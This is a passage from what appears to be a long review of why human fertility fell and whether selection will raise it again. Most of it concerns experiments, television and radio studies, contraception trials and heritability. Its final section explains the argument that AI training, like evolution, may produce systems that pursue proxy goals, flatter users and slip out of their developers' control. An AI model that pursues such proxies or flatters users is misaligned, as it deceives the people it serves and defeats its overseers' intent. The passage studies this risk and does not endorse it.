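The effect of adult deaths on men therefore appeared twice, at about the same size. The results for child deaths are harder to interpret. Women asked about child deaths gave an average ideal number of children 0.23 higher than women asked no questions, but 0.22 lower after adjustment. Random assignment should make the groups similar enough that adjustment changes little, so neither figure is reliable. Thinking about child deaths lowered men's ideal number, although parents who have extra children as insurance should want more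 when they expect some to die.

Virgo (2015), in *Are risk of mortality and morbidity determinants of abortion behaviour and attitudes*, asked about a decision closer to an actual birth. In one of two experiments, reminders of death made women more likely to say they would have an abortion if they were pregnant now. The other experiment did not replicate this effect, and men showed no significant effect. There was no evidence that reminders of death made people more favourable to births. The only consistent result from these British experiments is a modest rise in the number of children that young men call ideal.

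### Job prospects in Singapore

Few students in rich countries face much danger, but many worry about work. In *Effects of economic uncertainty and socioeconomic status on reproductive timing*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore tested economic uncertainty instead of violence. They expected the same split, with people from poorer homes wanting children sooner and people from richer homes later.

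In the first experiment, 267 Singaporean students imagined an annual performance review. Some read that they might be promoted, demoted or dismissed, and others read that they could expect a permanent contract. Among students from poorer homes, those who read about the uncertain outcome wanted their first child about 0.7 years earlier than those who read about the permanent contract. Among students from richer homes, they wanted it about 0.6 years later. Neither shift was statistically significant, but the difference between the two shifts narrowly was (p = 0.04).

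In the second experiment, 123 students read either news that graduate employment had hit a ten-year low or a story about lost keys. The news about jobs made students from richer homes want to wait about 2.6 years longer, which is a large effect. It did not significantly change the plans of students from poorer homes.

The two control groups also differed. Among students who read about lost keys, those from richer homes wanted children sooner than those from poorer homes. No such difference appeared among students who expected a permanent contract. Tan and colleagues suggest that people from richer homes feel able to take more risks when nothing threatens them, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. When they pooled both experiments, uncertainty delayed the desired first birth by about 0.9 years among students from richer homes and had no clear effect on the others,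 which supports only half of the original prediction.

Ordinary career planning could also explain that half. A student who learns that jobs are scarce may want to secure one before having a child, and students from richer homes may have more ambitious careers in mind. In experiments in Italy and Norway, people who considered good economic prospects became more inclined to have children, and bad prospects often had the opposite effect. *Economic Uncertainty and Fertility Intentions in Couples* (Vignoli, Minello and colleagues, 2020) describes one such study of 800 couples, who are better participants than single students because they can make the decision now.

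### Advice to a daughter and to a friend

Newson and colleagues used a role-play to test a cue from other people, namely whether the person giving advice is a relative. They recruited 379 women, mainly through the University of Exeter and a BBC radio programme's newsletter. Each read one of 16 stories in which a childless woman called Nicola asks an older woman, Barbara, whether she should have a baby. Barbara was Nicola's mother in half of the stories and a friend in the rest. Participants wrote Barbara's reply, then gave their own opinion.

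Compared with other participants, those who had played the mother had about twice the odds of favouring pregnancy when Nicola had a supportive husband and enough money, but about a quarter of the odds when Nicola's husband was dying and she wanted his baby. This fits the idea that relatives care about whether a child can be raised successfully, rather than simply wanting more births.

But the difference appeared only in the participants' own opinions. Neither the advice they wrote for Barbara nor her answer to Nicola's question depended significantly on whether Barbara was the mother or the friend. This is a serious gap because the theory is about what relatives tell one another. Newson and colleagues think participants playing the mother tried so hard to sound sympathetic that their written replies concealed the difference.

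Social norms had a much larger effect. Participants were about a tenth as likely to have Barbara say yes when Nicola was single and planned to raise a child without an acknowledged father as when she was about to be widowed. The practical difficulty was nearly the same in both stories.

The researchers also built a mathematical model to show how a small bias in advice could change norms over generations. In a simplified version, *p* is the share of people who favour large families and *a* is the share of influence that comes from relatives. Relatives who favour small families nevertheless teach the large-family norm with probability *b*, and non-relatives who favour large families teach the small-family norm with the same probability. Without natural selection, the next generation's share is

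*p*′ = *p* + *b*(*a* − *p*).

The share moves towards *a*, so norms eventually favour small families if most influence comes from outside the family. But the change is slow when the bias is weak. Suppose 90% of people favour large families and the influence of relatives drops from 90% to 30%. With *b* at 5%, the share who favour large families is still 81% after three generations. With *b* at 50%, it is below 38%. Natural selection for large families would slow the change, and it would be faster if people revised their views several times in a lifetime.

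The model also assumes that non-relatives actively favour small families. The role-play could not test this because it had no neutral adviser for comparison. Mothers may have leaned towards births in easy circumstances, friends may have leaned against them, or both.

### From an answer to a birth

Like Sng's experiments with crowding, these show a change in people's answers immediately after a cue, and the change may not last. Even a lasting change affects births only if the person acts on it years later, with a partner who may want something else. Few of the Singaporean students in the first experiment would remember a paragraph about a performance review by the time they hoped to have their first child, nearly eight years later.

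As a hypothetical illustration, if the 0.23 rise in British men's ideal number of children were typical, a third of it lasted, and half of that lasting rise led to births, each man would have about 0.04 more children.

### Small families on Brazilian television

Television exposes people to the same kind of cue for years. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) studied the spread of Rede Globo, the network that produced most of Brazil's popular evening soap operas. They examined 115 of these programmes broadcast between 1965 and 1999. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had only one. Brazilian women had 6.3 children on average in 1960 and still had 2.3 in 2000.

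People who choose to watch soap operas may differ from those who don't, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading. The researchers instead compared areas that Globo's signal reached in different years. Suppose that women in two areas both have a 12% chance of giving birth in a year. One area gets the signal and the chance falls to 10.5%, while in the other, still without it, the chance falls to 11%. The second area shows what would probably have happened in the first without the signal, so the estimated effect is −0.5 percentage points. With many areas and years, this method removes lasting differences between places and changes that affect the whole country.

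The actual estimate was also about half a percentage point, or 5% of the average chance of a birth. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in the middle and later part of their childbearing years, which suggests television led women to stop having children earlier more than it led them to start later.

The method fails if Globo tended to arrive where births were about to fall faster for other reasons. In that case, births should already have been falling faster in the years before the signal arrived, but the researchers found no sign of this. They also found some evidence that the soap operas mattered, not just having a television. Parents in areas with the signal were more likely to name babies after the characters, and a rival network that relied more on imported programmes had no similar effect on births.

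This is the best evidence in the section that admired role models with small families can reduce births. But the effect is small compared with Brazil's total decline of four children per woman. A 5% reduction is about 0.3 children when women have six and about 0.1 when they have two. The estimate would be too low if viewers also influenced neighbours without a signal to have fewer children.

### The dispute over 16 and Pregnant

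Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, studied *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV reality series that began in 2009 and followed pregnant American teenagers into motherhood. Because the series became available across the whole country at once, they compared areas by how much MTV young people had watched before it began, rather than by when it arrived. They concluded that the series reduced teenage births by 4.3%, and found that it increased internet searches and tweets about birth control and abortion.

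Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, argued that these figures provide no evidence about the effect of the series. Teenage births were already following different trends in areas with high and low MTV viewing, so the gap between them could have widened without the programme. The method also failed placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. The results on searches and tweets depended heavily on the periods and weights used.

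The criticism is damaging because the estimate depends on the areas having had similar trends, but it doesn't show that the series had no effect. Even if the original estimate were right, it would provide little support for prestige-biased copying, since the series showed how hard life was for young mothers. Viewers who decided to avoid that life would have been learning from other people's misfortunes rather than imitating people they admired.

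### Radio in Burkina Faso

The content of broadcasts also mattered in a randomized trial in Burkina Faso. *The Media or the Message* (Murray and Pouliquen, 2023) describes a family planning campaign that ran for two and a half years on 8 of 16 local radio stations. Modern contraceptive use was 5.9 percentage points higher in the campaign areas than in the other areas, where it was 29.5%.

The researchers also gave radios to 1,500 women. Those who got one listened for about an extra hour a week, roughly doubling their exposure to mass media, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Family Planning Mass Media Campaign in Burkina Faso*. In areas without the campaign, getting a radio reduced contraceptive use by 5.2 percentage points and made women's attitudes to gender more conservative. Exposure to mass media therefore does not always push people towards modern family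 habits, and the Brazilian effect probably depended on what Globo showed.

These are effects on contraceptive use, and a second trial in the same country shows why they may not carry over to births.

### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

*The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* (Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the common view that poor access to contraception keeps births high in West Africa. The trial ran from 2018 to 2021 and covered 14,545 households in 500 villages around 100 health centres. Married women received vouchers for free family planning at half of the centres, chosen at random, and vouchers for a 10% discount at the other half.

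Free contraception seemed to have plenty of room to affect fertility. J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso*, a summary from a network that supports randomized trials, reports that 31% of the women were using modern contraception at the start. Another 40% had an "unmet need" for it, which usually means that a woman wants to delay or avoid pregnancy but uses no contraception. About 41% said they could not afford contraception, and 70% accepted the vouchers.

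Free contraception had no effect on births over three years, even among women who had said they could not afford it, and the researchers could rule out even modest reductions. If women had used it to space their births, they should have had fewer in that period, even if they later had as many children as before. The result is therefore evidence against wider spacing as well as smaller families.

The women's wishes may explain this. About 92% wanted more children, and many wanted six in all. Cheaper contraception makes little difference if people want most of the births they have. The label "unmet need" may also have exaggerated demand, since a woman can say she would rather not get pregnant yet and still not mind much if she does.

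The researchers also tried to change people's views by holding debates on the pros and cons of large families in some villages and showing a film on the same questions in others. Neither affected births, with or without free contraception, and neither changed people's beliefs or their sense of what others approved of. One screening is a far weaker cue than years of Brazilian soap operas, so the lack of an effect does not contradict the Brazilian result.

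The trial also bears on the insurance argument. About half the participants believed that child mortality was as high as in their mothers' generation, although it had fallen since the early 2000s. Telling them about the fall did not reduce births. According to J-PAL, their own experience may have led them to doubt the information, or political instability and Covid-19 may have made the progress seem less important. The result is evidence that new information does not quickly reduce births, but births could still fall slowly as people see more children survive.

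### The older programme in Matlab

The Matlab programme in rural Bangladesh reduced births. Starting in 1977, local women visited married women at home about every two weeks in roughly half of the area's villages, offering a choice of contraceptives and help with side effects. The other villages had only the ordinary government services. In *Family Planning and Women's and Children's Health*, Joshi and Schultz (2013) used village data from 1974, 1982 and 1996 and found that fertility fell by about 17% in the programme villages relative to the others. At six children per woman, that is about one child fewer.

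The Matlab evidence is more open to other explanations than the evidence from Burkina Faso. Researchers did not assign villages at random, and the programme villages formed a continuous block, so something else about that part of the district could have contributed to the difference. The programme later added health services for mothers and children, which makes it hard to separate the effects of contraception and better child survival. But the researchers had data from before the programme began, and the difference lasted for nearly two decades.

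The two programmes also differed in what they offered. The vouchers in Burkina Faso made contraception free for women who could already get it at a health centre. In Matlab, visitors repeatedly brought it to women who often could not travel freely, and may also have reassured and encouraged them. Most women in Burkina Faso wanted more children. If many couples in Matlab already wanted to stop having children, better access would have let them do so.

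Access to contraception can therefore speed up a decline where people already want fewer births, but it is not enough where they don't. Even in Matlab, it explains only part of the decline, because fertility also fell greatly in the comparison villages. Across Bangladesh, fertility fell from more than six children per woman in the mid-1970s to little more than two. Together, the results of the two programmes fit the historical record, in which couples used withdrawal to have fewer children once they wanted small families.

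### Why an effect on births does not identify the mechanism

Some cues and services reduce births. The credible estimates are reductions of about 5% for Brazilian television and 17% for the Matlab programme, compared with the 60% fall from five children per family to two. The brief laboratory cues have no demonstrated effect on births. Several small causes could add up to a large decline, particularly if families that have fewer children influence their neighbours, but experiments that estimate the effect of one cause at a time cannot establish this.

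Evidence that a cue has an effect also doesn't show why people respond to it. The 5% effect in Brazil could have arisen because viewers copied the characters for their prestige, learned from the programmes how expensive it was to raise children in a city, or came to want clothes and furniture that left less money for another child.

The experiments on death have the same difficulty. Wisman (2005) used four experiments to test whether reminders of death affect men's and women's desire for children differently. A rise in men's ideal number of children fits life history theory, but it fits terror management theory equally well. According to this rival account from social psychology, people cope with knowing they will die by attaching themselves to things that will outlast them, such as children.

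Colleran notes that models of cultural evolution often lead to similar predictions to other evolutionary approaches, despite different assumptions. Experimenters could separate some explanations by varying one feature of a cue at a time. To test for prestige, they could show the same small family, with the same income and expenses, as either widely admired or largely ignored. If viewers copied only the admired family, information about costs could not explain the difference. An experiment on the status theory of Yong and colleagues would need to follow births for several years, not just measure how competitive people feel. Even a clear effect on births would not show that the response once raised fitness or that it lowers fitness now.

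## Genetic studies and whether low fertility will last

If small families lower fitness, and people partly inherit the tendency to have them, natural selection should favour those who still have many children in modern conditions. Low fertility would then be temporary. How soon it ended would depend on how strongly genes influence family size and whether modern life stays the same for long enough.

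### How selection could raise births

The selection differential for family size is the average number of children mothers have, counting each mother once for each of her children, minus the average for all women. It equals *V*/*m*, where *m* is the mean number of children per woman and *V* is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For example, if one woman has one child and another has three, the mean is two. Three of the four children come from the larger family, so the average counted by child is 2.5, and the selection differential is half a child.

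Children inherit only part of this gap. Heritability, written *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up, and so pass predictably from parents to children. A heritability of 0.2 means that such differences account for a fifth of the variation in family size in one population at one time. It does not mean that genes cause a fifth of anyone's births. The breeder's equation combines the two quantities:

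rise in mean fertility per generation = *h*² × *V*/*m*.

With a mean of 1.5 children, a variance of 1.3 and a heritability of 0.2, the rise is 0.2 × 1.3/1.5, or about 0.17 children. If variance and heritability stayed the same, fertility would reach 2.1 after four generations, or about 120 years. That generation would be 47% as large as the first. *Long-term population projections* points out that the time spent below replacement has a large effect on later population size, even if fertility eventually recovers.

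The prediction depends on several assumptions:

- The environment does not change in ways that affect births.
- Variance and heritability stay about the same.
- Parents and children resemble each other because of shared genes, not because of religion, money or upbringing.
- Genes that increase births do not reduce the children's own survival or reproduction.
- Migration does not alter the population.

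The least realistic of these assumptions is that the environment stays the same. South Korea's fertility rate fell by about 1.4 children between 1983 and 2023, eight times the rise that selection in this example would produce in a generation.

### What twin and family studies have found

Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest estimate is twice the difference between a trait's correlation in identical pairs and its correlation in fraternal pairs. If family sizes correlate at 0.30 in identical pairs and 0.20 in fraternal pairs, the estimate is 0.2.

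Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (1999) studied Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910 and between 1953 and 1964. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (Collins and Page, 2018) reports that, among women in the earlier group, the heritability of fertility rose from close to zero before the demographic transition to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during it. It remained substantial in the later group. The review *The Biodemography of Fertility* gives a range of zero to just over 0.4 for twin and family studies in general, and warns that an estimate from one population cannot predict heritability in another.

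The low starting point makes evolutionary sense. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* explains that selection removes variants that lead to fewer descendants, so variation can persist only in traits with a weak relationship to fitness. The later rise suggests that new conditions made old genetic differences matter. A strong liking for children may hardly affect the number of births where couples do little to limit them, but it can have a large effect once couples choose how many children to have. A mismatch would explain this pattern, but so would any other theory in which people began to control their family size.

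In Iceland, Lynch also found higher heritability in decades when people had fewer children. But such estimates are uncertain. Doubling the correlations he found gives a heritability of 0.38 from siblings but near zero from parents and children, probably because siblings share a household. Twin studies are designed to remove this influence, but identical twins may stay closer as adults and influence each other's decisions about children more than fraternal twins do.

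The family sizes of parents and their children are usually modestly correlated. The earliest studies, of the British upper classes, found correlations of 0.04 to 0.21 between mothers' and daughters' family sizes, according to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, describe the links as substantial and growing over time. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that the link has weakened in recent generations in France.

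Collins and Page also cite a Danish study of people born in 1968 and 1969. The 8.8% who had at least four siblings accounted for 15.1% of the group's births by the end of 1994. Nobody in the group was older than 26 by then, so what looks like rapid selection for large families may only reflect people from large families having children earlier.

Twin research by Zietsch and colleagues (2014) is more useful for judging whether small families are adaptive. They found that the genetic influences on number of children and number of grandchildren were identical. If children from small families went on to have many more children themselves, genes that increased the number of children should have done less to increase the number of grandchildren. The finding agrees with the Swedish family records.

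### What genome-wide studies add

Genetic researchers can also compare unrelated people, which avoids some of the problems with twin studies. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp and colleagues, 2015) measured how much more similar the reproductive histories of women in Britain and the Netherlands were when the women were slightly more similar genetically. Common genetic variants accounted for about 10% of the variation in number of children and 15% of the variation in age at first birth. The genetic correlation between the two traits was −0.62, so variants linked to an earlier first birth also tended to be linked to having more children.

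Genome-wide association studies look for genetic variants linked to fertility. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* describes a study of 343,072 people that identified three main locations in the genome linked to number of children. Even scores combining many variants predicted less than 1% of the variation in family size. A larger study of 785,604 people of European ancestry, by Mathieson and colleagues (2023), found 43 locations linked to number of children or childlessness. Some are also linked to puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis, menopause or age at first birth. Another top association is with the *FADS* genes, which help the body process fatty acids, according to *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations*.

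Kong and colleagues (2017) looked for genetic change in Iceland. They gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with years of education. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. This pattern was stronger in women, and it remained after adjustment for years of schooling completed. Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. Because the score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, Kong and colleagues suggested that the average genetic tendency toward more education could be falling two or three times as fast.

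The genetic trend is fast for evolution but small in everyday terms, at a tenth of a standard deviation per century, or up to three tenths on the faster estimate. Icelanders became much more educated over the same period, so social change easily outweighed it. The result gives some support to the idea that long education and having children late now reduce fitness. But the genetic link with fertility remained after adjustment for schooling, so other traits may also be involved.

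These scores are easy to misinterpret. People with different ancestry often live in different places and conditions, so a genetic variant can be correlated with education or number of births without affecting either. Parents' genes can also affect the home they provide, which makes an environmental influence on their children look genetic. Scores developed mainly from European samples predict poorly elsewhere and cannot show why groups differ. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists used fears about which people were having children to justify forced sterilization. A score for education does not measure anyone's worth or show who should have children, and neither does a trend in the average score.

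### Forecasts of a recovery

Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?*, question the common assumption that fertility decline is irreversible. They propose that selection could favour variants linked to high fertility. They also think the same small-family norm would be hard to maintain across a large, diverse population, and that modernization's growing demand for resources could eventually alter fertility.

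Collins and Page used the genetic argument to forecast fertility. The United Nations' method assumed that fertility in countries that had completed the demographic transition would fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation, using a heritability of 0.3 and generations of 30 years. The table gives their median forecasts for 2095–2100, based on the UN's 2017 data.

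| Region | Total fertility rate, UN method | Total fertility rate, with heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

They estimated a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100, compared with 11.3 billion using the UN's method.

The forecast depends heavily on how much family sizes vary. Collins and Page assumed a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. That makes the selection differential one child at any level of fertility, so births rise by 0.3 per woman in every generation. If most people have two children, the real variance can be much smaller. For example, 31 schoolteachers in a Polish town in 1978 had a mean of 2.65 children and a variance of 0.72 (Henneberg and Rühli 2026, *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*). At the same heritability, selection would raise their fertility by only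 0.08 per generation, though family sizes vary more in a whole population than in one profession. The Institute for Family Studies article *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* finds the forecast plausible but says it relies on strong assumptions.

Recent trends have not followed the forecast. World fertility is already close to the level that Collins and Page expected at the end of the century. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* (Aitken, 2024) describes 18 highly developed countries where births recovered until about 2009 and then fell again. These trends show that Collins and Page's equation cannot predict births over a few decades. They may still be right about selection, because social changes could be hiding its effect. They acknowledge that new cultural or environmental changes could delay a recovery.

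Fertility can also recover much faster than selection could raise it. In Kazakhstan it fell in the 1990s and then rose throughout the population, according to *Sustained and Universal Fertility Recuperation in Kazakhstan*. A recovery alone is therefore not evidence of genetic change.

### How new habits could keep fertility low

In the model by Kolk and colleagues, people inherit preferences about family size from their parents but can acquire lifestyles from other role models, as in prestige-biased copying. When a lifestyle that leads to small families first appears, people who are open to it adopt it and fertility falls. People who keep having large families despite the new lifestyle then make up a growing share of each generation, and fertility recovers.

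This recovery may never arrive if new lifestyles keep appearing. People who have large families despite long education may still have fewer children when another novelty spreads, such as a new kind of entertainment or a new way of finding partners. In the worked example, selection raises fertility from 1.5 to 1.67 in one generation, and a new habit that reduces births by 10% brings it back to 1.5. The estimated effect of Brazilian soap operas was half that size, so two such changes per generation would be enough to offset the rise. Colleran lists twelve hypotheses and classes only this one as an explanation of how low fertility is maintained.

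Collins and Page reply that future changes may have less effect. Child mortality in rich countries is already close to zero, people have effective contraception, and nearly as many women as men have jobs, so these changes cannot happen again on the same scale. The growing part of the population would also consist of people who had kept having children through similar changes. But Collins and Page accept that a new kind of change, such as very attractive virtual reality, could reduce births again.

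### High-fertility groups and people who leave them

The informal LessWrong discussion *Demography and Destiny* includes the argument that groups such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews will gradually become the majority because they have so many children. This could happen through upbringing alone, without any genetic difference. But high fertility is not enough if many of the children leave and adopt the family size of the surrounding society.

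A group that nobody joins from outside grows only if the share of its children who stay is greater than 2.1/*n*, where *n* is the number of children per woman. This threshold is 70% with three children per woman and 35% with six. The Amish are well above it, since women have around six children and common estimates are that at least 85% of children join the church as adults.

A simplified projection shows how much it matters whether people leave a high-fertility group. Suppose 1% of a population belongs to a group with six children per woman, and everyone else, including those who leave the group, has 1.5. The table gives the result after five generations, with the first generation's size set at 100.

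| Share of the group's children who stay | Group's share of the fifth generation | Size of that generation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 103 |
| 40% | 7% | 27 |

In both cases the group grows, and its children tend to have more children than other people's children do. But the whole population recovers within five generations only in the first case, after falling to about half its original size.

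The calculation also assumes that the group's fertility stays high. In the US National Survey of Family Growth, religious women had more children than other women, but completed fertility in both groups fell by about a fifth between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who described themselves as religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. If even the most fertile groups eventually have fewer than 2.1 children per woman, they can become a larger share of the population while their numbers shrink.

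Resemblance between parents and children therefore does not guarantee that a high-fertility group will grow. The Amish could be an exception because their birth rate and the share of children who stay in the community have both remained high, but a group that starts small needs several generations to change a national average.

### Could people become less able to conceive?

Aitken thinks a long period of low fertility could also make recovery harder by reducing fecundity, the biological capacity to conceive. He attributes the fall in births so far to social and economic causes, since it happened too fast for genetic change.

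His hypothesis has three parts. First, when couples want only one or two children, genes that make conception somewhat harder may have little effect on how many they have, so selection against those genes weakens. Second, fertility treatment allows people to pass on genes that would otherwise have left them childless. For example, men with certain deletions on the Y chromosome can become fathers if doctors inject a sperm into an egg, but their sons inherit the deletion. In Denmark and Australia, more than 5% of babies are now born after assisted conception. Third, pollutants may damage reproductive health directly and cause mutations in sperm and eggs.

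The evidence for a decline in fecundity is weak. Sperm counts have fallen in many countries, but they remain within the normal range and are a poor guide to a couple's chance of conceiving. More people use fertility treatment, but its use also depends on public funding and on how late couples start trying. Aitken acknowledges that no data show whether human fecundity is changing.

Selection on reproductive biology has not disappeared either. The largest genome-wide study linked family size or childlessness to variants involved in hormones, endometriosis and menopause, so biological differences still seem to affect births. Late childbearing may strengthen selection for the ability to conceive after 35, a possibility Aitken himself raises. Fertility treatment would also raise the rate of infertility slowly. If, hypothetically, 5% of children were born through treatment and their risk of infertility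 were 20% rather than 10%, infertility in the whole population would rise by only half a percentage point.

Henneberg and Rühli argue that the decline has already begun. They point out that about 5% of couples were infertile or childless before industrialization, compared with more than 10% now. But they call the evidence "equivocal" because the measures include different amounts of voluntary childlessness and delay. They also believe that birth control has reduced the heritability of fertility to almost zero, whereas the Danish twin study found that heritability rose as births fell.

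The most alarming result comes from a model in which everyone becomes infecund by about 2300. The model assumes harmful recessive mutations in ten genes, each with a mutation rate *μ* of 1 in 100,000, while the strength of selection *s* declines. The share of people who are infecund rises each generation by 10 × √(*μ*/*s*), or about 3 percentage points at first.

This calculation is mistaken because, in standard population genetics, √(*μ*/*s*) is the frequency of a harmful recessive gene variant when new mutations balance selection, not the number of extra people affected in each generation. A person needs two copies to be affected, so the share of people affected through each gene is the square of that frequency. Across all ten genes, that is 10 in 100,000 people when *s* is 1. If selection then stopped, new mutations would raise this to only about 11 in 100,000 after fifteen generations.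 Dominant mutations or many more genes could produce a faster rise, but the model gives no reason to expect universal infecundity by 2300.

Aitken's more cautious hypothesis is compatible with selection for wanting children. People could come to want larger families but find it slightly harder to conceive, and births would then rise or fall depending on which effect was stronger.

### What coming generations could show

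The forecasts make different predictions about the descendants of large families and about couples who are trying to conceive.

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection brings recovery (Collins and Page) | Births rise for several generations while living conditions change little, as people with inherited tendencies towards large families become more common | Descendants of large families keep adopting small ones, even without major new social changes |
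| New habits prevent recovery (Kolk and colleagues) | New lifestyles repeatedly reduce births, including among people whose parents had large families | Births keep rising even though new lifestyles continue to spread |
| High-fertility groups bring recovery | The groups keep having large families and few of their children leave | Their births fall, or too many children leave to sustain growth |
| Fecundity declines (Aitken) | Couples of the same age and health take longer to conceive in each generation, and genetic evidence supports an inherited cause | Time to conception stays the same, or improves when pollution falls |

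Annual birth rates alone cannot test the genetic forecast, because a rise of 0.17 children per generation is about 0.006 a year, too small to distinguish from short-term changes such as South Korea's recent recovery. Researchers would need to follow families for several generations and check whether genetic variants linked to larger families were becoming more common. Comparing siblings who inherited different variants would help to separate the effects of genes from those of a shared home.

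## The argument from human fertility to AI goals

Natural selection has so far left most people with motives that now produce few descendants, although it may in time favour those who have large families in modern conditions. Some AI safety researchers take this mismatch as a warning. Evolution shaped human minds by keeping whatever raised fitness, yet people use contraceptives. Developers shape AI systems by keeping whatever raises a score, so those systems may also come to pursue something nobody intended.

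### The argument in steps

1. Natural selection kept genes that raised fitness, and over many generations this produced human minds.
2. Those minds pursue proxies, such as sex, status and sweet food, rather than fitness itself.
3. The proxies used to go with fitness, but new technology and new ways of living have weakened or broken the link.
4. AI training also keeps whatever raises a measured score.
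5. A trained system may therefore pursue proxies that went with a high score during training.
6. In new conditions, the system may remain capable but use its abilities to pursue those proxies at the expense of the goal its designers intended.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train them mainly by gradient descent, without writing goals into them directly. A program measures how well the network did on some examples, calculates how a small change in each parameter would have affected the result, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that improves it.

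| | Human evolution | AI training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Some organisms leave more descendants than others | Gradient descent adjusts parameters | Selection works on whole organisms, while gradient descent calculates a change for each parameter |
| Criterion | Fitness | The training score | Developers choose the score for a purpose, and evolution has no purposes |
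| Design | The genome | The parameters, or only the network's layout and learning rules | A genome builds a brain that then does most of its own learning |
| Result | Desires for sex, status and children | Learned goals | A network may have no goals in the ordinary sense |
| New conditions | Contraceptives, cities, mass media | Situations and options absent from training | Developers can retrain a system much faster than selection can change people |

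The difference in purpose matters because AI training can fail in two ways. The score may be a poor measure of what developers want, for instance if it counts how often people approve of an answer when the developers wanted helpful answers. Or the score may be right and the system may still learn a different goal. Human evolution can illustrate only the second failure, since nobody chose fitness as a measure of anything else.

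Training may fail to remove an unintended goal if that goal leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended one. Suppose one system tries to help its users and another tries to please them, and they act differently in only one training situation in 1,000. In 100 tests chosen at random from those situations, there is about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that they behave identically every time. They would then get the same score, and the tests would give no reason to prefer either. After release, users may put the system in situations where helping and pleasing them require different actions half the time.

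### How the argument developed

The technical vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). An optimizer, in this sense, searches through possible plans or designs for ones that do well on some objective. Gradient descent is the "base optimizer". If it produces a network that itself searches for good plans, that network is a "mesa-optimizer" and its objective is the "mesa-objective". Evolution is also a base optimizer, and human brains are mesa-optimizers. Plants also evolved by selection but don't try to achieve anything, so selection doesn't have to produce a mesa-optimizer.

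Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the "behavioural objective", the goal an ideal observer would infer from how the system acts. Someone who watched an ancestral band might have inferred that its members wanted descendants. The members' own objectives were different, and even today few people care how common their gene variants become. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the earlier term "optimization daemons" because it came out of discussions about humans and evolution and made the systems sound like people.

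Eliezer Yudkowsky added in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that human behaviour diverged from fitness only long after people took up farming. Technologies including contraception then arrived in a burst too fast for selection to follow, and many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed at once. He thinks rapid growth in an AI's abilities could similarly undo whatever had kept it well behaved.

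Nate Soares made a similar argument in 2022 about what he calls the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (TekhneMakre and Cannell, 2023) quotes his example. Apes could not have reasoned that eating and sex would spread their genes, so they had to act on hunger and pleasure. Humans can follow that reasoning, but it did not become their reason for eating or having sex, and they invented condoms. If Soares is right, a mind can understand the criterion that shaped it without adopting that criterion as a goal.

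Later that year, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares separated two claims that he thought people were confusing. The first, which he hoped was uncontroversial, is that people regularly give up fitness for other things they value. The second is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, it would not produce a particularly good future. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second.

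Yudkowsky and Soares, the co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument to general readers in a 2025 book. They contend that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Besides fertility, they use the example of sucralose, according to *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*. People evolved to like sweet foods because those foods supplied energy, and then they made a sweetener that supplies none.

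*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, also explains why selection would produce proxies. Squirrels with an urge to hide nuts survived more winters, although no squirrel understood winter. A squirrel that stored nuts in order to leave descendants would have needed a far more sophisticated brain. Selection favored whatever worked at the time, and simple urges worked long before animals could plan. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also favors whichever mechanism most easily improves the score, and they suggest that recent AI systems' tendency to flatter users is an urge of this sort.

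This explanation is more useful than the bare comparison because it gives a condition under which we should expect proxies, namely that a simple urge improves performance before the system can represent the intended goal. But AI training may happen in a different order. Language models learn a good deal about what people mean by "helpful" from ordinary text before developers train them to be helpful, whereas a squirrel's ancestors had no similar chance to learn the concept of a descendant. This earlier learning makes it easier for training to reach the intended goal, but doesn't guarantee it.

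### Did selection have a target?

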